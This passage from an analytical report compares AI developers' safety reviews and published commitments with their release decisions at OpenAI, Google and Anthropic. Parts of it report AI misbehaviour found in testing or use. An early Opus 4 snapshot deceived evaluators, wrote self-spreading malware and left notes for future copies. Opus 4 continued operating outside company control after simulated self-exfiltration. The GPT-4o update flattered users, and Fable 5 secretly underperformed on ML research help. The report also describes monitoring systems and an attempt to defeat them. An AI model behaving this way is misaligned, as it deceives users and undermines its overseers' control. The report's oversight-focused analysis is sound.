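Murati could testify directly to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not to what Kwon or another lawyer had told Altman. There may therefore have been a misunderstanding between the two men, and Murati called the difference between their accounts "misalignment". Even if Altman had misunderstood, a model would have reached the public without a review because of legal advice that the company's lawyer said he had not given.

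Murati prevented OpenAI from bypassing the review. Her account does not include the safety board's conclusion or OpenAI's response, so it is unclear whether OpenAI followed the board's advice or overruled it. The procedure was fragile, because the review depended on one executive checking a colleague's claim with the lawyer. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles such doubts, though Leadership can still decide without it.

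If the model had not gone through the review, outsiders would probably not have learned this from the system card. Testimony can reveal an attempt to bypass a review even when the attempt fails.

#### How independent the witnesses are

Murati had reasons to favour neither side, and she criticised both, which makes her testimony easier to believe than if it had helped only the side that called her. After leaving OpenAI, she founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. But she had also signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and she criticised the directors for dismissing him, saying that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". In the same testimony she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

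Several other people have accused Altman of dishonesty, but not all of them are independent of Murati. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote a 52-page memo to the board accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to thezvi, most of its examples rested on screenshots from Murati's Slack. He also infers that she was a key source for Hagey's book. Toner, too, spoke to Murati before the dismissal. The memo, the book and the testimony may therefore not be three separate confirmations of the exemption story, since all three may trace back to Murati.

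### No finding from the court

The court never decided whether Murati's account was true. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and others in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had filed too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors did not rule on the merits. According to DW, the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

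The verdict therefore neither supports nor discredits the witnesses. Even a ruling on the merits might not have dealt with the safety board, since Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business. The evidence about reviews came up largely because the two sides disputed whom to trust. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination. OpenAI generally responded that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of xAI. That is a fair point about why he sued, but it does not address what Murati said, since she was not a plaintiff.

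Her testimony is sworn evidence that OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to challenge. Musk's wider claim that OpenAI betrayed its mission remains an allegation.

### Google's Bard

At Google, the dispute is over whether a manager changed the assessment record. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had judged the company's chatbot, Bard, unready for release, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for such reviews, then altered their risk evaluation. According to the Times' unnamed sources, she removed the recommendation against the launch and played down the dangers.

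The classification of this decision depends on which version of the document counts as the record. Google overrode the reviewers' draft if they advised against release, but followed the manager's final version if she accepted a release. In that case, a researcher who received only the final version would record a match.

Managers are entitled to edit their staff's work and may improve an evaluation by doing so. But removing a recommendation is different from correcting a fact, because it hides the objection from the people making the decision. A manager who disagrees with a recommendation can pass it on with her reasons for disagreeing.

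### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major model to which OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, which was new in the spring of 2024. OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date, and three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. In the article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, one of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe.

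The testers completed their evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Fortune (2024), also relying on unnamed sources, reported nine days. Either is a short time for a procedure that can involve outside auditors and evaluators with doctorates in biology.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also asked for anonymity, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." The team had prepared by rehearsing for several weeks and by arranging for evaluators in different cities to be ready as soon as the model was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

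He also described a "fallback plan" that company leaders, including Murati, had agreed to in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. If the plan was genuine, a bad result could still have kept the new version from the public even though the launch date was fixed, which makes the case less serious than the party invitations suggest.

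However, the plan covered only alarming results. If the results had been ambiguous and the advisory group had needed another two weeks to interpret them, the group would have had to choose, with the launch date approaching, between clearing a model it did not fully understand and pushing for the older one. The Post's sources did not describe such a dilemma, and employees had expected the model to pass.

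OpenAI's decision partly fits the category "decided before the record was finished", because the company chose the release date before the tests began and left open only which version to release. Nobody in the article claims that the testers advised against release, so there is no evidence of an override. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She cited extensive internal and external tests, and said that OpenAI initially held back multimedia features to continue its safety work.

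Statements by two well-known employees who left the company offer limited evidence about the GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of future AI systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was criticizing the company's culture and gave no details about the tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests.

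### Shorter tests in 2025

After GPT-4o, Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for the process in future. A year later, eight people familiar with the company's testing told the Financial Times that testing time had become shorter. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some testers of o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering, had less than a week. Swan recounts in *Safety Versus Profits* that one person testing o3 called the rush "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

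Comparing six months with under a week probably overstates the change, because it sets the whole testing period for one model against the shortest access anyone had to another. METR had three weeks with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. A company may also need less time as it automates its tests and learns from earlier models. Even so, METR wrote under its own name that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal further abilities or risks, which is firmer evidence than an anonymous complaint.

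METR also tested an earlier version of the models than the one OpenAI released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that this was common and called it "bad practice". OpenAI replied that the earlier versions were "basically identical" to the final ones. If OpenAI is right, the practice does little harm. But if further training changed a model in some important way, OpenAI could follow the reviewers' advice exactly and still release a model they had not tested.

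None of the people quoted said that anyone had advised against releasing o3, so the report is not evidence that a review was overruled. They complained that the assessment record had become thinner. A thinner record also makes a later mismatch between the assessment and the release decision less likely, because testers with only a few days will find fewer reasons to object.

### What these cases can support

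| Case | What the reviewers advised | What the company did | Relation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, 2022 | Approved one of three | Not known for the other two | Unclear | Insider accounts in a book |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No review; OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | Microsoft ran the test | Bypassed | Sworn testimony; Microsoft confirms the model |
| Model said to be exempt | Not known | Sent it to the safety board | Attempted bypass that failed | Sworn testimony; a reported screenshot |
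| Bard, 2023 | Not established; their manager reportedly changed the evaluation | Released it | Overridden or followed, depending on which version counts | Press reports; the manager's reply |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | No known objection | Released it in May | Date decided before the tests | Anonymous sources on both sides |
| o3, 2025 | No known objection | Released it | Unclear | Anonymous sources; METR's own statement |

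Of the six cases, only Bard may have been released against the formal advice of the company's own reviewers. The other five involve a missing review, a review that someone tried to avoid, a misreported approval or a hurried test. These are serious in different ways, but counting them together would not give an override rate.

These cases also do not show how common such problems are. A journalist has little to write about when a safety board approves a model and the company complies, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to call a witness to describe a routine review. Microsoft says the safety board reviewed several frontier models, and those reviews may have fully followed the rules. Kokotajlo's remark that the procedures rarely slowed anything down is about frequency, but a safety board that delays few releases may be weak, or the models it reviews may not need to be delayed.

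OpenAI appears in five of the six cases, which too may reflect the scrutiny it has received as much as its conduct. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, a co-founder sued it, and two sets of journalists investigated it at length. Thezvi, one of Altman's harsher critics, still considers OpenAI more responsible in its releases than many competitors, though less so than Anthropic.

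Many of the witnesses had left OpenAI on bad terms or had taken sides in the lawsuit. In 2025, well before she testified, Campbell and eleven other former employees had asked the court to consider their arguments in the Musk case. But opposing OpenAI often went against the witnesses' financial interests. Todor Markov, another of the twelve, told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, to be free to criticise the company.

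The agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign points to a bias in the opposite direction. Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing staff from disparaging the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing their shares. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back and would release former employees from the clause. But while the threat existed, it gave people who had seen a bypassed review a strong reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who advised Kokotajlo's group, pointed out that traditional whistleblower protections generally cover reports of illegal activity. Skipping a voluntary safety review in 2022 may well have been legal, so an employee who reported it could have had little protection.

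## Releases withheld, narrowed or reversed after a warning

AI developers have also retrained models, limited who could use them and withdrawn them after someone raised a concern. Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Their documents usually make clear what they decided, but a company that holds back a model after a warning may have other reasons, such as the cost of running it, fear that a competitor will copy it, or a wish to look responsible.

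### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, saved partway through training. Apollo advised against deploying that version "either internally or externally". Anthropic published the advice when it released the finished model in May 2025 (Anthropic's *System Card* (2025)).

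Most of Apollo's tests instructed the snapshot to pursue some goal "at any cost" and put it in situations where deception would help. The snapshot deceived strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still advised against deployment because the snapshot schemed so often.

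Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour. They attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a user talks to it. Some early versions would plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic then changed the training over several rounds, one of which restored a relevant dataset that staff had accidentally left out. It concluded that the finished model was about as cautious as its predecessors.

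Anthropic also noted that none of the tests used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and that invented company names such as "SocialMedia Co." made it hard to judge how the model would behave in real use. These are fair reservations about the absolute level of risk, but they do not explain why the snapshot behaved so much worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, a difference Anthropic itself called "highly concerning".

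Anthropic has no results from Apollo's tests on the final, repaired model. It inferred from its own automated audits, which used similar scenarios, that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other released models. Outsiders can tell that Anthropic did not release the version Apollo rejected, but not whether the released version would have passed. Running the same tests again would have been the most direct way to find out.

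It is also unclear how much difference Apollo made. Developers normally replace early snapshots before launch, so Anthropic gave up little by not releasing this one. Its staff had found the same problem themselves and would probably have tried to fix it without outside advice. The warnings together seem to have changed the model, but Apollo's advice may only have confirmed a decision Anthropic was already making. Anthropic's response also does not make clear whether its employees had used the rejected snapshot, although Apollo had advised against internal deployment too.

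#### Stricter safeguards for one of two models

A separate assessment clearly affected the terms of the release. Anthropic's policy at the time set standards of protection called AI Safety Levels. After testing Opus 4 on tasks related to biological weapons, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the third level, ASL-3, so it applied that level as a precaution. Sonnet 4 had not improved enough in the relevant abilities to need ASL-3, so Anthropic released it under the less strict ASL-2. The ASL-3 safeguards blocked all the harmful responses when testers reran their biology prompts on Opus 4.

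The assessment best explains why Anthropic added the costlier protections only to the model with the more worrying results. Publicity or general caution would have applied to both models.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with at least one known problem mostly unfixed. In test scenarios built to look as if Opus 4 had already copied itself from Anthropic's servers without permission, the model generally carried on operating outside the company's control. The problem remained because Anthropic added targeted training against it only very late. The company accepted the risk because it expected its security to stop a real escape and had found that its models rarely started one. Nobody is known to have advised against release on these grounds, so this was not an override.

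### Two models limited because of their hacking ability

Anthropic made a much more costly decision in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. These partners, including Amazon Web Services, formed a consortium called Project Glasswing to make existing software harder to attack. Anthropic described the model as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

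The formal risk ratings do not seem to have forced Anthropic's decision. A blog summary by harshitrathod (2026) lists the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released.

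Anthropic therefore seems to have been stricter than those ratings alone required. The company's next Risk Report also left cyberattacks, the danger that Project Glasswing was meant to address, out of its core threats, an omission that thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A researcher who compared only the formal ratings with the release would struggle to explain why Anthropic held the model back.

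Cost might explain why Anthropic restricted the earlier model. A company short of computing power has a good reason to limit access to its largest model, and safety makes a better public explanation than a shortage of chips. Anthropic later released a new model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic says the two score about equally on most tasks, but that Fable 5's results are closer to those of the older Opus 4.8 when a request triggers its safety filters. This is some evidence against the cost explanation, because if cost had been the main concern, Anthropic would have had more reason to limit how much people used the model than which subjects they could ask about. But Anthropic may have gained computing capacity by then, so the later release doesn't establish why it restricted the earlier model.

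Commercial interest is harder to dismiss as a motive in one part of the Fable 5 release. At first, the model gave deliberately worse help with machine-learning research and did not tell users. This could slow dangerous research, but also Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic changed the rule after sharp criticism from outside developers and researchers, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The model still limits this help, but it now refuses such requests or passes them to a less capable model, and tells the user in either case.

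Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is its clearest case of narrowing a release because of a dangerous ability. Other aspects of how it handled the model have been disputed, including whether it published its analysis of the model on time.

#### GPT-6 Astra

The order of events is clearer for OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI announced its concern about the model's hacking ability in early August 2026, and by 14 August it was slowing the release for that reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When OpenAI released the model in September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to selected testers.

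The warning came before the release, and OpenAI limited the same ability its assessors were worried about. Both facts suggest the assessment shaped the decision. A general shortage of computing power would not explain why OpenAI singled out hacking features.

Security concerns are a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have made any company nervous about selling hacking tools. The break-in is probably much of the reason OpenAI isolated its internal work more strictly, and it may have made executives more willing to accept the limits on customers. The two explanations are hard to separate because the break-in was also evidence of what OpenAI's models could do.

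The delay was also short, as OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing the concern. That may have been enough time to build good safeguards, but the assessment changed the terms of the release far more than the timing.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after some of its own testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

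The problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Some of these experts worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed that risk for a while, but the release process didn't include a test for it.

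OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few experts' subjective impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

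The expert testers expressed unease, but OpenAI's account does not include a recommendation against release, so this was not clearly an override. A researcher would record a match if they counted only the formal tests, but a mismatch if they treated the testers' remarks as advice. Sycophancy is also not among the three dangers in the Preparedness Framework, so even a perfect review of catastrophic risks would have missed the problem.

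Hindsight may also make the warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and its account does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. The warning was a good reason to wait if testers rarely complained, but it meant little if they complained about nearly every update.

#### What OpenAI changed in its approval rules

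Before the update, the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination, where a model makes things up, and deception, but mainly to track progress. After the withdrawal, it promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or human judgement, even when A/B tests look good
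- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise addresses the mistake most directly, because it allows testers' impressions to outweigh good statistics. It does not specify how many testers must be uneasy, how sure they must be, or who decides when they disagree. OpenAI could follow the new rule and still make the same choice, as long as someone formally considered the objection first.

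OpenAI says it withdrew the model because of what it learned from early use, including user feedback. The warning before launch did not stop the release, but it later helped OpenAI understand what had gone wrong. Embarrassment may have made the company act faster. The withdrawal was also fairly easy, because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

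### Model 2: no public release, but heavy internal use

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk and revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. The system is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to offer it to customers. But employees were already using it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

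Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. Some accounts instead attribute the lack of a public release to safety concerns. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, cites misalignment and cybersecurity.

Anthropic says it never planned to release Model 2, so there may have been no release for a warning to stop. Thezvi suggests other possible explanations: the model may be highly specialised for internal work, it may be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic may fear that a release would speed up its competitors. Without a recorded recommendation against release, Model 2 should not count as a case of a heeded warning.

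Anthropic reviewed the internal use, but the review was "much shorter" than the one it conducts before a public release. In thezvi's account of the Risk Report, the review consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and nearly all the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first allowed limited use in parts of the company with better controls, and expanded it later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before deployment.

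A shorter review makes sense for some dangers, because employees are less likely than anonymous customers to ask for help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic can watch how they use the model. Starting with a small group is also a sensible way to gather evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide.

But Model 2 is strongest in AI research, where internal use may be riskiest. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to find the causes of past technical problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is well short of that, but automated AI research is one of the main dangers in the company's framework, and a model can speed up research without being released to the public.

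Anthropic also said in the Risk Report that it was less confident in its assessment of that danger than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. At the same time, it relied on a shorter review.

Monitoring makes up for some of this. Anthropic uses older Claude models to check much of what its internal models do, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. Someone from METR tried to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Thezvi is not fully reassured, noting that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

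The company did not release Model 2 to customers, but it exposed its own code and training data to the model after a lighter review.

At least one other developer has used models widely inside the company before outside testing was complete. It reported this when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether their external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. A warning from such tests could still change the public release, but it would come too late to prevent the first internal use.

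### The objection that companies advertise their caution

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells the world that the model is powerful. Anthropic's 244-page system card for Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model it did not make commercially available. Customers and investors could read the card as evidence that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. Some people accused the company of lying about the model, though thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thought it safe to assume that the claims were legitimate.

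A decision can be good publicity and still be a response to real danger, though the objection has some force. A better test is what the company gave up. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time, which was a real loss even if the attention helped it later. It gave up nothing it had planned to sell when it withheld Model 2. It gave up little with the early Opus 4 snapshot, since it could repair the model and release a later version.

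The less flattering disclosures are easier to believe. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that it had accidentally left out a dataset, or from printing an outside organisation's advice against using its model. OpenAI likewise admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. These admissions may still have helped both companies appear honest, especially as they had dealt with the problems before disclosing them. Admitting a danger that is still present would be stronger evidence.

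Defenders of the companies can reply that the publicised cases may understate how often companies heed warnings, since outsiders rarely hear about a model that executives dropped on their reviewers' advice.

Some models may have been withheld after warnings that were never made public, but that possibility does not justify assuming there are many. Anthropic says it trains many versions it never intends to release, which suggests that most unreleased models stay inside the company for ordinary reasons. The August Risk Report also describes Model 1, which is broadly similar to the Mythos models and which Anthropic does not expect to use widely inside or outside the company. It may just be a less useful experiment. Counting every such model as a heeded warning would make almost any AI developer look cautious.

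Anthropic's Risk Reports already describe some unreleased models, so Anthropic could easily add whether anyone had advised against releasing each model or using it internally.

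## Published commitments compared with actual releases

Outsiders can check some public promises without a leak or a witness by looking at whether the promised document or safeguard was in place on the release date. Documents are much easier to check than safeguards, because anyone can see whether a system card is on a company's website, while a filter runs on the company's own servers. The best-known cases therefore involve safety reports that were published late or not at all.

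A company that has not published a document has broken its promise only if the promise covers the model in question and the deadline has passed. Companies accused of breaking a promise usually dispute one of these points, and vague wording in the promise often helps them.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made promises to the White House that applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A new flagship from a company behind its competitors would fall under the second version but not the first.

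### Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025

Google made three promises about public reporting before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). At the White House, it agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. Each report was to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reporting on what advanced systems can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

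The events of 2025 ran as follows:

- Late March: Google released the model without a model card, its name for a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that the announcement did not mention safety once.
- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
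- 9 April: Fortune reported that there was still no card. Google had not answered questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.
- 16 April: Google published a six-page card. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, one of them "coming soon".
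- 17 April: Fortune published Google's response that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".
- 27 June: Google updated the card, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

The White House promise very likely covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Whether Google missed a deadline is less clear, because none of the promises, as Fortune quotes them, sets a date for publication, and Google was still calling the model a "preview". The company said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, when the final version came out.

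But the public could already use the preview, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. A safety report is most useful when people start using a model, and a promise to publish one means little if the company can keep it by publishing at any later date. On the most natural reading of its promise, Google was about three weeks late.

The card also seems to have been less detailed than promised. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and said it lacked key results, such as details of attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. Google had promised the White House the results of adversarial testing. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) also reports that experts had difficulty assessing the model's risks from the card.

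Bankston suggested two explanations for the gaps, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, and might still not have. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all Google users.

Google may have decided on the release before the assessment record was finished, or it may have done everything its reviewers advised and not told the public. Its statement that it completed "assurance evaluations" before the release supports the second explanation, but the public documents are not enough to confirm it. A late card shows that disclosure was late, but it is only weak evidence of how the company reached its decision.

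Google seems to have been more careful with Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for the same model. In its *Gemini 2.5* announcement, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because the system was "defining the frontier". Google may have delayed the release until the safety assessments were recorded, though it may also have needed more time to make the new feature work well.

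### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it also released in spring 2025. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

This reason fits the White House promise if the "current industry frontier" moves forward as companies release better models. That is the more natural reading, because under a fixed standard companies would eventually owe a full report on almost every model they released. But the text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of current models, so a stricter reader could take the frontier of July 2023 as the fixed standard. The promise would then probably cover GPT-4.1, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o.

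OpenAI's reason is weaker as an argument about safety, because a model can be behind the frontier and still cross a risk threshold. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would consider a model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan point out that it is unknown whether the more capable GPT-4.1 exceeded that level.

OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini by the day after their release. Earlier in 2025, it had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. Within a few months, the company had published one report on time, published another late and declined to write a third, but a list of missing reports would include only the last two.

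xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* mentions this as an example of a company failing to follow through, and gives no explanation from xAI. The final version of the framework appeared only in August, so xAI could argue that the promise was still a draft when it released the model. That would be a weak excuse, because a company that publishes a draft policy invites people to rely on it.

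### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the analysis was due weeks earlier.

The argument depends on section 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0. When Anthropic decides to "publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than any in its latest Risk Report, it must "publish a discussion (in our System Card or elsewhere)" of how the new model changes the report's analysis. The rule allows no extra time after a public deployment.

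Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and then gave it to what it called "a small set of external customers". By 7 April, many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. That day, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations, and published the system card and a separate update on alignment risk.

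#### What counts as a public deployment

The policy does not define "public deployment". The post's author thinks it should mean any use outside Anthropic, in which case the duty arose when the first partners received the model. Those partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the author argues that a misaligned model could do unusually widespread damage through such companies.

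One commenter, Rohin, replied that "public deployment" naturally means a deployment that the general public can use. On this reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish anything when it did, because Mythos Preview was never on sale to the general public.

However, Anthropic cited the rule when it explained its decisions in Mythos Preview's system card, and added that the model was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in its previous Risk Report. This suggests Anthropic considered the limited release a public deployment. Rohin accepted that the passage weakly implied this, but thought Anthropic might have copied it from an earlier card or written it while it still planned a general release.

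A third reading is that the public deployment began on 7 April, with the announcement and the wider group of organisations. Anthropic would then have published on time. The author calls the distinction between the first partners and the later 40 organisations "extremely unprincipled". It is also unclear when the 40 organisations received access. If they had it before 7 April, Anthropic would not have published on time under this reading either.

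Rohin's reading is closest to ordinary English, but under it the policy would have rules for internal use and for general release but none for a model given to dozens of outside companies. The author's reading covers that case and fits what Anthropic wrote in the system card. A breach is therefore plausible, but the main evidence for it is one paragraph that Anthropic may have drafted carelessly.

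The discussion under the post contains no official reply from Anthropic. Another commenter argued that people shouldn't defend the company by saying its promise was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could avoid such disputes by writing clearer promises. This criticism is fair whichever reading of the promise is right.

#### The 30-day rule for internal use

The post also examines whether Anthropic missed a second deadline. The 30-day limit for internal models starts when Anthropic determines that a model poses "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". If Anthropic had determined this on 24 February, the discussion would have been due by 25 March. Publication on 7 April was on time only if Anthropic made the determination on or after 9 March, or if the model never met the condition.

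Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It is unclear whether this increase is "significant". The author put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and got the answer that there was a strong case that the rule applied, but the author was less convinced. The policy sets no deadline for deciding this, so Anthropic cannot miss the 30-day limit until it has decided that the limit applies.

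Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally on the same day that it published version 3.0 of the policy and its Risk Report. Commenters in another LessWrong discussion, *From Claude Mythos' system card*, considered whether the company had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report. One pointed out that Anthropic could have kept it out more cleanly by waiting until 25 February, which makes the shared date poor evidence of deliberate evasion.

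The post's author does not think the late publication itself raised the risk of catastrophe much, but worries that a company that fails to follow a simple checklist will do worse with harder decisions under pressure. This worry is reasonable, but a late document is little evidence of whether Anthropic listened to its own assessors.

### Scoring many companies at once

Instead of examining single cases, several groups have scored many companies against the same list of criteria.

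Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 53%. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 items and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company that keeps a promise without publishing evidence gets the same score as one that ignores it. Companies have good reasons not to describe how they protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which probably explains part of the average score of 17% in that area.

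One indicator comes close to measuring whether safety staff have any influence. Companies earn the point if they empower their trust and safety team, for instance by giving it authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, partly because they had built safety assessments into their launch preparations. OpenAI did not, despite having the highest total score. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than three months after the study period ended, which shows that giving a safety team a formal role before launch does not guarantee that the public will see its findings on time.

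#### The quality of safety frameworks

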